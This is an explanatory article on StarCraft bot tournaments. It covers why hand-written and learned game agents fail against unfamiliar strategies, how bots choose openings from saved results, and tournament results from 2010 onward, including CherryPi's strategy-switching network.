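# What real-time strategy bot competitions reveal about how game-playing agents fail against unfamiliar opponents

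## What is a StarCraft bot, and what makes one brittle?

StarCraft is a series of real-time strategy games from Blizzard Entertainment in which each player builds an economy and an army at the same time and tries to destroy the opponent's base. A StarCraft bot is a program that plays the full game by itself. Hobbyists, students and research groups have entered bots in open tournaments since 2010, mostly for *StarCraft: Brood War* (1998) and later also for *StarCraft II* (2010).

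Some of these bots win most of their tournament games but lose heavily to a plan that a competent human player would recognise and stop. This fault is usually called brittleness, which here means a large fall in win rate against such a plan. Losing to a stronger player or to everybody does not count. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement of its own StarCraft II agent, used the phrase "brittle and inflexible" for the systems that had tended to struggle with such games.

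### A one-on-one match

Each player begins with a main building and a few workers. The workers collect two resources, minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings that produce or unlock units, research and fighting units. A player can also expand by founding a second base beside fresh minerals. An expansion is expensive and takes time to pay for itself, and until it does, the player has fewer fighting units than an opponent who spent the same resources on an army. Much of the strategy in the opening minutes comes from this trade-off.

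Each player chooses one of three races. Terran units are versatile, Protoss units are strong but slow and expensive to produce, and Zerg units are weak, cheap and quick to produce in large numbers. For each race, players have worked out build orders, the planned sequences of buildings and units that open a game. Liquipedia's *Build order*, a page in the players' own encyclopedia, describes most of them as a balance between aggression and economic investment. In a rush, which is at the aggressive end, the player gives up economic growth to attack before the opponent is ready.

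Neither player can see what the other has chosen, because a "fog of war" hides every part of the map outside the sight of a player's own units. Players therefore send an early worker to scout. Liquipedia lists what the scout should look for. Few workers and many unit-producing buildings point to a rush, an early double investment in gas points to fast technology, and no gas at all usually means an early expansion. A base with unusually few buildings suggests that the opponent has hidden some elsewhere, perhaps near the scouting player's base.

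Meanwhile, the fighting units need orders. The game advances 24 times a second, and a player may control up to 200 units. Players call handling individual units in battle "micro" and keeping production and expansion going "macro." Bots can give orders faster than humans, which can hide weak strategy for a long time.

Strategy changes far more slowly than unit control. In *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues estimated that switching unit control takes about one second, switching tactics about thirty seconds and switching strategy about three minutes. A player who has spent the first few hundred minerals on a second base cannot turn it back into soldiers when the scout reports a rush. The player needs different buildings to produce the new units, and the attack may arrive before they are ready. Many bots fit the survey's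 claim that the build order "completely determines" a player's long-term strategy. The claim is too strong for good human players, who adjust after scouting and sometimes put up misleading buildings to deceive enemy scouts.

### Hand-written bots and learned agents

Most tournament bots are hand-written, meaning that their decisions follow rules and searches set by a programmer. One common design is the finite state machine, in which the programmer defines states such as "attacking" or "gathering resources" and the conditions for moving between them. Ontañón and colleagues judged such hard-coded designs "easily exploitable by adaptive opponents". Bruce Nielsen's hand-written bot Locutus won the 2019 AIIDE, a long-running annual tournament for Brood War bots. In a description reproduced in *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition* (Churchill and Kelly, 2019), Nielsen said that nearly everything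 in Locutus came from a fixed opening or from reactions such as building mobile detectors once the enemy can cloak its units.

*StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, surveyed fifteen bots active in 2017. All fifteen used rules, and the paper's table lists only five as using any machine learning, though the text also describes a neural network that chose units for a sixth, cpac. The typical bot chose one of several prepared strategies at the start and followed it to the end. Only a few attempted a drastic change when the opponent did something unexpected.

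A learned agent makes most of its decisions with a policy, a model trained on games to turn what the agent has observed so far into its next action. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar's policy as a neural network that takes in everything observed since the start of the game and gives a probability to each of the roughly 10^26 actions possible at every step. Many learned agents improve through self-play, which means training against current or past copies of themselves. AlphaStar instead started from human games and then trained against a growing population of rivals, a method known as league training.

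When a hand-written bot fails, its author can usually find the missing rule in the code. A learned agent has no list of rules to check, and its gaps depend on which situations came up in training and how often. Learning also does not guarantee flexibility. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) compares two learned agents against twelve opponents, six of them absent from training. The more elaborate agent, which has a component for selecting strategies, won at least as often as the plainer one against eight of the twelve, and it took 97 of 100 decisive games between the two. Yet it built the same light units against nearly every opponent, while the plainer agent varied its army, so the extra wins did not come from adapting. Each method was trained only once, so the margins could shift, but the result suggests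 that an agent can have a high win rate without being adaptable.

### Rush, expand, defend

Suppose that two players each choose one of three plans before the game, without seeing the other's choice, and keep to it. They can rush, expand (put money into the economy first) or defend (build protection early). Churchill and Kelly's tournament report uses the same three plans to illustrate how strategies can beat one another in a circle: rush beats expand, expand beats defend, and defend beats rush. The table below uses invented percentages to show how often the plan in each row beats the plan in each column. The last column gives each plan's average win rate against a field of opponents of whom 60% expand, 20% rush and 20% defend.

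| | vs rush | vs expand | vs defend | vs the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 80% | 25% | 63% |
| Expand | 20% | 50% | 70% | 48% |
| Defend | 75% | 30% | 50% | 43% |

Rush's 63% win rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% + 0.2 × 25%. A bot that always rushes would therefore finish well ahead in this field, and its author might think it the strongest of the three. But it would finish ahead because so many expanders happened to enter, and it still loses three games in four to any bot that defends. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws.

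A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents, and rushing is the best response to this field. Defending is the best response to a player who always rushes, expanding is the best response to one who always defends, and rushing is the best response to one who always expands. The three plans form a cycle, which no single ranking can describe. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defines a cycle as a chain of strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last.

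A player can escape the cycle by choosing plans at random in the right proportions. If a plan's edge is its win rate minus 50, rush has an edge of 30 points over expand, expand has 20 over defend, and defend has 25 over rush. Suppose the player rushes, expands and defends with frequencies r, e and d. An opponent who always rushes then has an average edge of 30e − 25d. One who always expands has 20d − 30r, and one who always defends has 25r − 20e. Setting all three to zero, with the frequencies adding to one, gives r = 26.7%, e = 33.3% and d = 40%. Against that mixture, every plan wins half its games on average. Each plan's frequency is proportional to the edge between the other two. Defending is the most common choice because rush beats expand by the widest margin, and if the player defended less, an opponent could win more than half its games by always rushing.

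If both players use this mixture, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. Exploitability measures how far an agent is from equilibrium, as the difference between how often the best possible counter-strategy beats it and how often that opponent would win against perfect play. In a symmetric game like this one, the win rate against perfect play would be 50%. Always rushing has an exploitability of 25 percentage points, always expanding 30 and always defending 20. A rush would win 63% of games against a player who copied the field's proportions, giving that player an exploitability of 13 points. Choosing each plan a third of the time reduces exploitability to 1.7 points, and the equilibrium mixture reduces it to zero. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*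 (2025) points out that in plain rock-paper-scissors, any policy without randomness is maximally exploitable.

The equilibrium mixture is safer, but it wins only 50% against the field of expanders, where the rusher wins 63%. In *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) tested the choice between playing the equilibrium and deviating from it with real hand-written bots, treating several entrants of the 2015 AIIDE tournament as the available strategies. Deviating helped against opponents who chose their strategies badly. In *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games*, Tavares (2017) concluded that a player needs the equilibrium for protection against strong competitors.

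Cycles also occur in real games. The top three bots at the 2011 AIIDE tournament were all hand-written, and they formed a cycle. Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* reports that Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30. In 2017, a single cycle included all of the top ten bots. Churchill and Kelly found no real cycle in 2019, however.

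Openings used by human professionals also beat one another in a cycle. *zvz opening nash equilibrium* (Distefano, 2017), a post on a players' forum, uses win rates from professional games between two Zerg players. An early attacking opening ("9 Pool") beat a greedy one ("12 Hatch") 74% of the time, the greedy opening beat a middle course ("12 Pool") 62% of the time, and the middle course beat the early attack 54% of the time. The equilibrium is 30% early attack, 60% middle course and 10% greed. Other players on the forum objected that the samples were small and that maps and distances change the odds. Distefano acknowledged that the frequencies apply only until scouting brings information. Since even professionals lose most games in some match-ups, one bad match-up does not prove that a bot is brittle. A competent player limits the damage by scouting and varying the opening.

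Full games contain far longer cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if each player can pass n bits of information to the other through moves before the result is settled, then the game contains a cycle of about 2^n strategies. This is possible because strategies can identify each other by their early moves and then win or lose according to any prearranged table of results. They estimate that n is at least 36,000 for ten minutes of StarCraft. Nobody trying to win would play most of these strategies, and they expect cycles to shrink towards the top of the skill range, where outcomes depend more on skill than on style. They proved only that the cycles exist, but they support the hypothesis that cycles shrink with data from nine games.

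### Unfamiliar opponents of different kinds

Reports of a bot's defeat often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

An agent may meet a strategy absent from its training or design. If the example had no defenders and three expanders for every rusher, the bot that always rushes would win 72.5% of its games. Its author would see no sign of trouble until the bot met a defender, against which it wins only 25% of the time. Overmind, the hand-written bot that won the main event at AIIDE in 2010, had a similar weakness. Churchill recounts that its team did not enter in 2011 because early attacks by any of the three races beat it easily.

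Learned agents have the same problem when they train mostly against agents like themselves. In the card-game experiments of *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), the training recipe that did best against all four outside opponents came near the bottom when the trained agents played one another. Its agents had met fixed opponents in nearly 60% of their late training games, about twice the share of a rival recipe. However, a lower score against new opponents is weak evidence of brittleness on its own. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) includes a method whose strategies had a 45% win rate against opponents seen in training and 26% against unseen ones. The paper attributes this to the method never having learned strong play, and the unseen opponents may also have been harder.

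An opponent that adapts over repeated games can exploit a predictable bot with a familiar strategy. Suppose that a player expands for ten games against the constant rusher, loses eight of them, and defends for the next ninety. The rusher ends with about 30 wins in 100. It loses so often because it is predictable, even if its author tested it against defenders and knew the weakness. A bot can protect itself by mixing its plans or by adapting in turn, as many tournament bots do with saved results. Single games against strangers hardly test whether a bot can be exploited this way. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's games against the public, played under an anonymous account, do not directly measure how far opponents could exploit it over repeated games.

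The hardest test comes from an opponent that searches for a weakness in a frozen agent, one that no longer learns. The opponent can play thousands of games and keep whatever works. Freezing the agent makes this search much easier. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which trained challengers against a fixed copy of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, explains that once the agent's policy stops changing, the challenger faces an ordinary learning problem with a stable environment, and a small network is enough to attack the agent.

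Even the equilibrium mixture doesn't protect against an opponent who searches for plans outside the table. For example, a fourth plan, such as an early air attack, might break even with rush, beat expand 60% of the time and beat defend 80% of the time. It would then win 65% of its games against the "unexploitable" mixture. Tavares concedes that a real bot that has solved the choice between whole strategies may still lose to low-level actions that the table leaves out. Such a loss counts as brittleness if a competent player could have stopped the attack, but not if the attack would have beaten anyone, because then the searcher has found a better way to play.

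Measuring a bot's exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible response to it, which nobody can compute for StarCraft. In large games, researchers therefore train a challenger and measure how much it wins. *NashPG* (2025), for example, trains a new challenger for 10,000 updates against the fixed policy. The result is only a lower bound, as *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) notes, because a better challenger might win more. Winning shows that the policy has a weakness, but a challenger may fail only because its training didn't find one.

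## What happens in a tournament when opponents can learn from earlier games?

A bot in a StarCraft tournament may play the same opponent a hundred times or more. The longest-running tournament has let bots save their results between games since 2012, so it shows how a predictable bot fares over a long series. Nearly all of these bots were hand-written, and their "learning" usually means choosing among openings that a programmer had prepared.

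### Three competitions

Ben Weber ran the first AIIDE competition in 2010 at the University of California, Santa Cruz, starting every game by hand on two laptops. The main event was a knockout of about 60 games, and Churchill recalls complaints that the results depended too much on which bots were drawn against each other. Churchill and Michael Buro took over in 2011 and made it a round robin, in which every bot plays every other and the bot with the highest overall win rate wins. New software started the games automatically, so they could run 30 for each pair of bots, or 2,340 in total.

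CIG, named after the Computational Intelligence in Games conference, had its first winner in 2011 and drew many of the same bots. SSCAIT, the Student StarCraft AI Tournament, also began in 2011, as coursework for 50 students at Comenius University in Bratislava, and opened to outsiders a year later. According to Čertický and colleagues, SSCAIT ran a ladder for most of the year, with games streamed live one at a time, and held a tournament each winter. In the 2017/18 tournament, 78 bots played each other twice, and the sixteen with the most wins advanced to a knockout bracket.

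A bot can learn almost nothing from two games, so AIIDE is the best place to look for the effects of learning. Each pair of bots there played about 184 games in 2012 and 110 in 2017. Far fewer bots entered in 2023, which left time for 290 rounds, according to *AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot*.

### Saved files and the choice of opening

Until 2012, bots could not save anything between games. In *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, Buro and Churchill (2012) reported that many bots with an early attack had beaten their opponents the same way every game in 2011. For the 2012 tournament, they gave each bot one folder to read from and another to write to. In each round, every pair of bots played one game on the same map. The tournament software copied each bot's written files into its read folder only after the round ended, so no bot gained an advantage from playing late in the round. Buro and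 Churchill expected the change to force bots to carry a wider variety of strategies.

A bot with several openings and a file of past results faces a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown odds, who must decide how often to play the best machine so far and how often to try the others. Trying the others may reveal a better machine, but it costs money if the gambler was already playing the best one.

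UAlbertaBot in 2012 and CherryPi, a bot that Facebook's AI researchers entered in 2017, both used a standard rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"). The usual version of the rule gives each opening a score:

score = w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of games the bot has played with that opening against this opponent, w is the number of those games it won, N is its total number of games against this opponent, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the opening's win rate so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the bot uses the opening and grows slowly while the bot uses others. After trying every opening once, the bot always plays the one with the highest score.

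Suppose that a bot has three openings and has played 20 games against an opponent:

| Opening | Record | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 wins in 12 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| B | 3 wins in 5 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 1.69 |
| C | 0 wins in 3 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The bot plays B next. C scores higher than A even though it has won none of its three games, because three games are weak evidence. If B loses the next two games, its score falls to 1.37 while C's rises to 1.44, and the bot tries C a fourth time.

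This persistence loses games in a tournament. A bot might have one opening that wins half its games against some opponent and another that never wins. Over 110 games, UCB1 would play the second opening about 14 times, so the bot would win about seven fewer games than if it always played the first. Another opening that never wins would nearly double the loss. An author who adds a bad opening for variety can therefore make the bot weaker.

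MegaBot, which Čertický and colleagues also describe, chose one of three complete bots, Skynet, Xelnaga and NUSBot, before each game. It used a simpler rule called epsilon-greedy, which makes a random choice with some small probability, epsilon, and otherwise picks the option with the highest estimated value. With epsilon at 10%, a bot with the record above would play B about 93% of the time and A and C about 3% each. The random choices ignore the records, so they are as likely to land on an opening with 50 losses as on one with two.

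MegaBot's estimates also gave recent games more weight. It scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and after each game it moved the chosen bot's value part of the way towards the new result. This helps against an opponent that changes. UCB1 assumes that each opening has a fixed chance of winning, which is false when the opponent is also learning. Suppose one opening has won 40 of 50 games and an alternative has won 4 of 20, and the opponent then learns to beat the first every time. A bot using UCB1 would lose 26 games in a row before trying the alternative, because old wins count as much as new losses. A bot that always chose the opening with the highest value, and moved that value a fifth of the way towards each new result, would switch after seven losses.

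### Early results of the rule

UAlbertaBot entered the 2012 tournament with three early Protoss attacks, which used Zealots, Dragoons or Dark Templar. Churchill reports that using UCB1 to choose among them raised its win rate from 60% at the start of the tournament to 68.6% at the end. But the Dragoon and Dark Templar attacks were poorly implemented, and the bot eventually learned to use the Zealot attack every time. By Churchill's account, it would have finished second instead of third if it had done so from the first game.

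For 2013, UAlbertaBot's developers removed both weaker attacks, except that they kept Dark Templar for games against Skynet, which had defended badly against them the year before. UAlbertaBot won the tournament by almost ten percentage points. Better combat simulation and bug fixes also contributed, so the change of openings only partly explains the win. Still, the developers could study one year's results and choose openings before the next tournament, whereas the bot had to use up a game each time it tested an opening.

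Rival authors could also learn from earlier games. After UAlbertaBot won in 2013, several of them wrote strategies specifically to beat it, and the unchanged bot came seventh at AIIDE in 2014 and tenth at CIG in 2015. Some of that fall must be due to opponents getting stronger in general. With only small changes, the bot came third in both divisions of SSCAIT in winter 2014, which surprised its author, David Churchill.

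Saved files also did not force bots to become more varied. Chris Coxe's ZZZKBot won CIG in 2015 with a single strategy, the "4 pool," which sends Zerglings (small, cheap melee units) as early as the game allows. At AIIDE the same year it came second, winning 87.83% of its games, although each opponent had 90 games to find a counter. Many opponents had no counter prepared, and a bot that chooses among its existing openings cannot create a new one.

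### What one bot learned in 2015

Florian Richoux's Aiur did have an answer to ZZZKBot. Aiur was a Protoss bot with six openings, and *AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* gives the number of games it played with each one against every opponent. These are its results against ZZZKBot:

| Aiur's opening | Games | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon rush ("cheese") | 4 | 0% |
| Rush | 2 | 0% |
| Aggressive | 4 | 0% |
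| Fast expansion | 3 | 0% |
| Macro (build a large economy and army) | 4 | 0% |
| Defensive | 73 | 41% |
| All | 90 | 33% |

Aiur quickly found the right opening, a defensive one, and used it in four games out of five. It tried other openings in the remaining 17 games. At the defensive opening's win rate, it would have won about seven of those. The average bot won only 12% of its games against ZZZKBot, so Aiur did far better than most. But it still lost most of its games to an attack it had correctly learned to expect, because it carried out the defense poorly. It won only 13% of its games with the defensive opening on maps with two starting positions, compared with 54% on larger maps, probably because an attacker on a two-player map doesn't have to search for the enemy base.

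In the same records, Aiur settled on a fast expansion against IceBot and won 98% of 58 games with it, but it settled on a rush against LetaBot and won 96% of 56. Neither opening did as well against the other bot, since the rush won only three of six games against IceBot and the fast expansion won only four of eleven against LetaBot.

Win rates across all opponents can be misleading, so Aiur's openings are best compared by their results against the same opponent. The defensive opening had the lowest overall win rate, 61%, and the rush had the highest, 87%. But Aiur used the defensive opening mostly against hard opponents, including in 84 of its 90 games against UAlbertaBot, and the rush mostly against opponents it could beat. A developer who saw only the overall rates might remove the defensive opening and always rush, even against the hard opponents.

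Aiur sometimes learned badly too. Against Ximp on four-player maps, it won the only game in which it used a fast expansion, yet it played an aggressive opening in 42 of 45 games and won 19% of those. After 45 games, UCB1 would give the expansion a score of 3.76 and the aggressive opening 0.62, so a bot using UCB1 would have tried the expansion again. Aiur may have relied on older records in which the expansion had done poorly. Bots can start a tournament with such records. *AIIDE 2019 what Steamhammer learned* describes how another bot, Steamhammer, entered the 2019 tournament with records of earlier games against many of its opponents and gradually replaced them with new ones.

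### The 2017 AIIDE tournament

In the 2017 tournament, learning from earlier games changed which bot won. The 28 bots played 41,580 games over 110 rounds. The top three finished within two percentage points of each other, and the fourth, cpac, was ten points further back.

| Bot | Wins | Games | Win rate | Learned between games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZZZKBot | 2,465 | 2,966 | 83.11% | Yes |
| PurpleWave | 2,440 | 2,963 | 82.35% | Yes |
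| Iron | 2,417 | 2,965 | 81.52% | No |

Igor Dimitrijevic's Iron had won the year before and led for most of the tournament. Its win rate slowly fell while those of ZZZKBot and PurpleWave rose, and both passed it near round 85. If the organisers had stopped after 80 rounds, Iron would have won again. It finished 48 wins behind ZZZKBot, or fewer than two games per opponent. (Čertický and colleagues print PurpleWave's win rate as 82.53%, but the figure in the table is calculated from their own count of wins.)

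This is good evidence that opponents learned to exploit Iron. Iron played by the same rules throughout, so apart from chance and the rotation of maps, only its opponents could have caused the decline. The evidence about the other two is less direct because their opponents were also learning. But the field's average win rate stays at 50%, so a bot whose win rate rises is improving faster than its opponents.

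ZZZKBot's win shows how well learning can exploit brittle opponents, but it is poor evidence that the bot itself was robust. *2017 Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* (Churchill and Kelly, 2017) describes another bot, Iron, as using the same build order every game but trying to react to what its opponent built. ZZZKBot did roughly the opposite. It used saved results to choose among four one-base rushes for each opponent, but it had almost no control of units in battle and could not found a second base. Coxe called it a "cheesy N-trick pony" and attributed its success to the number of bots that could not handle such attacks. PurpleWave, by Dan Gant, is a better example of breadth. It combined openings with plans for the middle and late game, and chose among them by past results, opponent, race and map.

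The final results also contained the ten-bot cycle mentioned earlier, in which each bot won its series against the next: ZZZKBot, PurpleWave, Steamhammer, CherryPi, Iron, Microwave, Arrakhammer, Tyr, cpac, McRave and back to ZZZKBot. McRave finished seventh but won its series against the champion, ZZZKBot, and sixth-place CherryPi won against Iron.

However, the length of the ten-bot cycle in 2017 does not by itself show how badly the ranking failed, or whether the wins were narrow or lopsided. If every bot beat all those ranked below it, except that the tenth beat the first, that one upset would create a cycle through the entire top ten. The 2017 cycle needed several upsets. In 2019, when no such cycle appeared, Churchill and Kelly recorded Locutus and PurpleWave well ahead of everyone else, at 90.24% and 88.89%.

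### CherryPi against KillerBot

A knockout match gives a bot much less time to learn. In the 2017/18 SSCAIT bracket, CherryPi lost 0–3 to KillerBot, a bot by Marian Devecka, and dropped into the losers' half of the draw. It won every match there, then beat KillerBot 4–2 in the final. Čertický and colleagues write that CherryPi won by using its experience from the earlier games.

That explanation fits how CherryPi worked, since it kept a fixed list of strategies for each opposing race and chose among them by applying UCB1 to their past results. But nine games are too few to establish it. If CherryPi's four wins had fallen at random among the nine games, all four would have landed in the last six about one time in eight. Three losses could at most have steered it away from the strategies that had just failed, and with a long list and so few games, UCB1 is still mostly trying strategies out.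 CherryPi had finished only sixth at AIIDE that autumn, where it had 110 games against each opponent, so UCB1 did not guarantee success even with many more games.

### Tournaments since 2018

Unchanged bots continued to decline. Iron returned to AIIDE in 2019 without an update and came fifth, winning 52.08% of its games, although the smaller field probably had fewer weak bots to beat. Aiur, unchanged since 2014, won 71% of its games in 2015 but only 31% in 2018. It still used past results to choose among its six openings, but the new opponents were better prepared for all of them. Against CherryPi, it won only 2 of 100 games, each with a different opening, and neither opening won again.

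If a bot is strong enough, its opponents may not find a way to beat it, even by learning from earlier games. In the 2021 AIIDE competition, Stardust, the successor to Bruce Nielsen's Locutus, won 1,291 of its 1,350 games (95.63%). BananaBrain came second with 79.70%. Steamhammer and Microwave each played Stardust 150 times and never won, so neither had a successful opening to repeat. Nielsen's page for Stardust says the bot is mostly optimised for tournaments between AIs, so it may not be as dominant against humans.

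A learning bot with no good option keeps experimenting. *AIIDE 2022 what Steamhammer learned* reports that Steamhammer had no good opening against BananaBrain that year, so it tried many bad ones. Steamhammer's author had given it hints based on games from a public ladder, and one suggested opening, a mass Zergling attack, sometimes won when BananaBrain expanded too early. The useful idea came from the author, and the bot's own search mostly confirmed that the alternatives were worse.

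Nine bots entered in 2023, and the lead changed again during the tournament. *AIIDE 2023* (2023), a blog post by Steamhammer's author, reports that BananaBrain passed Stardust near round 145, about halfway through, and finished ahead by 84.54% to 83.43%. Stardust also did some learning, but its results gradually declined after round 50, apparently because its opponents made better use of their saved results.

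Stardust still had a winning record against all eight opponents, including 52% against BananaBrain, according to the full results table in another post titled *AIIDE 2023* (2023). BananaBrain came first because it did better against most of the others. Its largest advantage over Stardust was against UAlbertaBot, which rushed with all three races and finished eighth. BananaBrain won 99% of its games against UAlbertaBot, while Stardust won 91%. Averaged over eight opponents, that gap is worth one percentage point overall, nearly the entire margin of victory.

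Similarly, UAlbertaBot beat every other bot more than half the time in 2015 but finished fourth, because it played a random race and one of its three races could not beat some of the weakest bots. In a round robin, a bot can gain more in the ranking by raising its win rate against a weak bot from 90% to 99% than by learning to beat a close rival. A bot can therefore take first place without having learned to beat the previous leader.

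Shifts in the results between two bots are also easy to mistake for the bots adapting to each other. Steamhammer led McRave at the start of the 2023 tournament, fell behind, and recovered late to finish with 49% of their games. Steamhammer's author first wrote that McRave had figured out how to play against it, but McRave's saved records showed the same opening in every game against Zerg opponents, including Steamhammer. The swings more likely came from Steamhammer's own experiments or from chance.

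AIIDE has continued with small fields. Steamhammer came sixth of ten with 51% in October 2024 and sixth of eleven with 49% in October 2025, according to *tournament history*, a log of its results. Its author, Jay Scott, released a new version for AIIDE 2026 that October. Scott (2026) writes in *Steamhammer* that the version playing a random race had lost rating points on the BASIL ladder despite playing better, because its opponents had improved rapidly in recent months. He suspects that their developers were using AI to write code. The leading bots had changed little. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), a test of bots written by language models, still used Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain as the top human-written opponents.

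### Learning between games and adapting within one

All of these learning rules act before a game begins. Čertický and colleagues found that most bots in 2017 still kept to their chosen plan during the game, even though expert players thought the bots' armies, buildings and openings had improved. Some bots did try to adapt. McRave chose its technology according to the enemy units it had seen. Steamhammer in 2019 predicted its opponent's plan before the game and then tried to recognise the actual plan during play, though it could be wrong at either step.

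A long tournament can hide this weakness. A bot might lose its first ten games to an unfamiliar rush, switch to a defensive opening and win 80 of the next 100. It would finish with 80 wins in 110 games, or 73%, despite losing every game in which the rush was new to it. A human who used that rush in a single game would have beaten it. Even first-round results may not show how a bot handles an unfamiliar opponent, because the bot may have brought records from earlier tournaments or openings that its author prepared for that opponent.

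Even a long series does not always help a bot adapt to an opponent. In 2023, McRave finished three places above UAlbertaBot but lost 65% of their games over 290 rounds, even though UAlbertaBot always rushed. Neither bot had an update that year, and UAlbertaBot had also upset McRave in the previous tournament.

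## How have learned agents fared in open competition?

Few learned agents have entered StarCraft tournaments, so the tournaments' evidence about brittleness comes mostly from hand-written bots. Some Brood War bots have contained trained parts, and two teams trained neural networks to make strategic decisions during the game. Training takes much less computation in smaller real-time strategy games, where agents that learned nearly all of their play have won open competitions and beaten the best humans.

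### Trained parts in Brood War bots

In their survey of fifteen bots from 2017, Čertický and colleagues marked five as using machine learning, though their methods varied widely. KillAll chose which units to produce by Q-learning, which estimates from experience how well each available action will turn out. Recent versions of tscmoo experimented with neural networks for strategy. Krasi0bot's author said that it also used neural networks, but the code was private, so nobody else could check. StarcraftGP used an evolutionary method to write the code of other bots. ZZZKBot only followed rules for choosing among its rushes based on past results.

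The table also marks bots inconsistently. It leaves out marks for cpac, whose network had learned from a large collection of recorded games which units to choose, and for CherryPi, which chose its openings from past results much as ZZZKBot did. The organisers of the 2017 AIIDE tournament had offered graphics processors, which large neural networks usually need, but no entrant used them.

CherryPi's 2017 results therefore provide little evidence about learned play. *CherryPi Survey*, the form Mella, Gehring and colleagues filled in for the tournament, describes the bot's eight authors as "AI tinkerers", some of them machine-learning researchers. They built the bot from separate modules so that they could later replace hand-written ones with trained ones. When it came sixth at AIIDE, with a 69.08% win rate, and won SSCAIT that winter, its only learning was still the choice of strategy before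 each game.

For AIIDE 2018, Facebook AI Research added a neural network that could change CherryPi's strategy during a game. The bot came second, according to the team's *Hello, Github!* (2018). Samsung's SAIDA won. MIT Technology Review reported that Samsung's researchers had hand-coded SAIDA to choose its strategy based on the opponent's approach. They were also working on a version trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, but it wasn't ready in time.

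### CherryPi's strategy-switching network

*High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (Gehring, Ju and colleagues, 2018) describes how the network chose among CherryPi's 25 hand-written build orders, each of which the bot could use for a whole game. Every five seconds, the network received the number of units of each type that the bot could see on both sides, the bot's resources and technology, the map and the current build order. It then estimated the bot's chance of winning if it switched to each of the other build orders. The bot switched if the highest estimate was at least one percentage point above the estimate for its current build order.

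CherryPi normally ignored the network for the first six minutes, because the bot had seen too little of the opponent. It could switch earlier only if it detected a rush or an attack from buildings hidden near its base. The opening was therefore still hand-written, as was everything the bot did after choosing a build order.

The team first trained the network on 2.8 million games in which CherryPi switched to a random build order at random moments. These games covered the results of switching in many situations, including switches that a sensible player would never make. The team then trained the network further on games in which the bot mostly followed its estimates.

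The team tested four variants of the network against the training opponents and against two bots it had kept out of training. No bot could learn between games in these tests.

| | Training bots | Locutus | McRave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 79.3% | 38.7% | 55.6% |
| Switching (four variants) | 87.8–88.8% | 57.9–63.5% | 69.3–72.5% |

The network helped CherryPi more against Locutus, which was not among the training bots, than against the bots it trained on. CherryPi's win rate was 41 points lower against Locutus than against the training bots without the network, and 24 to 30 points lower with it. The remaining gap reflects Locutus's strength and is not a sign that the network was brittle. This is the best evidence from Brood War that a trained component can help against an opponent absent from its training.

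However, neither opponent was entirely new. The team's list of opponents includes older versions of both Locutus and McRave, so the test mostly shows that the network could handle updates to familiar bots. Results against the two also varied considerably between sets of games. The two variants that kept track of enemy units after they went out of sight did about one point better against the training bots, but had no consistent advantage against Locutus and McRave.

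The tournament was a harder test because rivals would enter new and updated bots. Gehring (2018) writes in *Build Order Switch Retraining Has Arrived* that the team had trained the network against publicly available bots and could neither train nor test it against the newer ones. The version of CherryPi entered at AIIDE won only 17% of its games against the version of SAIDA entered there. After the tournament, many entrants released their new bots. The team added an opening, retrained the network for longer against stronger opponents, and raised CherryPi's win rate to about 55–60% against a later version of SAIDA.

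The weakness could be fixed within weeks, but this required having the opponent to train against and a person to write the new opening. The improvement doesn't show whether the retrained network would do better against the next unfamiliar bot, or how much of the gain came from training rather than the opening.

Gehring also describes a game that the retrained bot lost to SAIDA. CherryPi held off the first attack, and its estimated chance of winning rose. But its army relied too heavily on Zerglings, which could not keep SAIDA's army confined to its base. CherryPi correctly switched to another build order about fourteen and a half minutes into the game, but this was too late to produce a different army. SAIDA's army broke out a minute or two later and won.

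### LastOrder

LastOrder, by Sijia Xu and others at the Chinese video company Bilibili, used a network to choose each large-scale action in turn, such as the next unit, building or upgrade, rather than a complete build order. Jay Scott, who wrote Steamhammer, read the bot's code for *LastOrder and its macro model* and found that hand-written code checked whether each chosen action was possible and then carried it out. LastOrder also kept the opening choices of Overkill, an older hand-written bot.

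It is hard to tell which of the many actions in a long game caused the final win or loss. LastOrder's developers therefore rewarded the network according to the current game score. They also gave it a form of memory, so earlier observations could affect later choices in the same game. Many copies of the bot played at once, each exploring different variations, and the training gave extra weight to games with surprising results. Scott thought this was too much for one hobbyist, and mentions a cluster of 1,000 machines.

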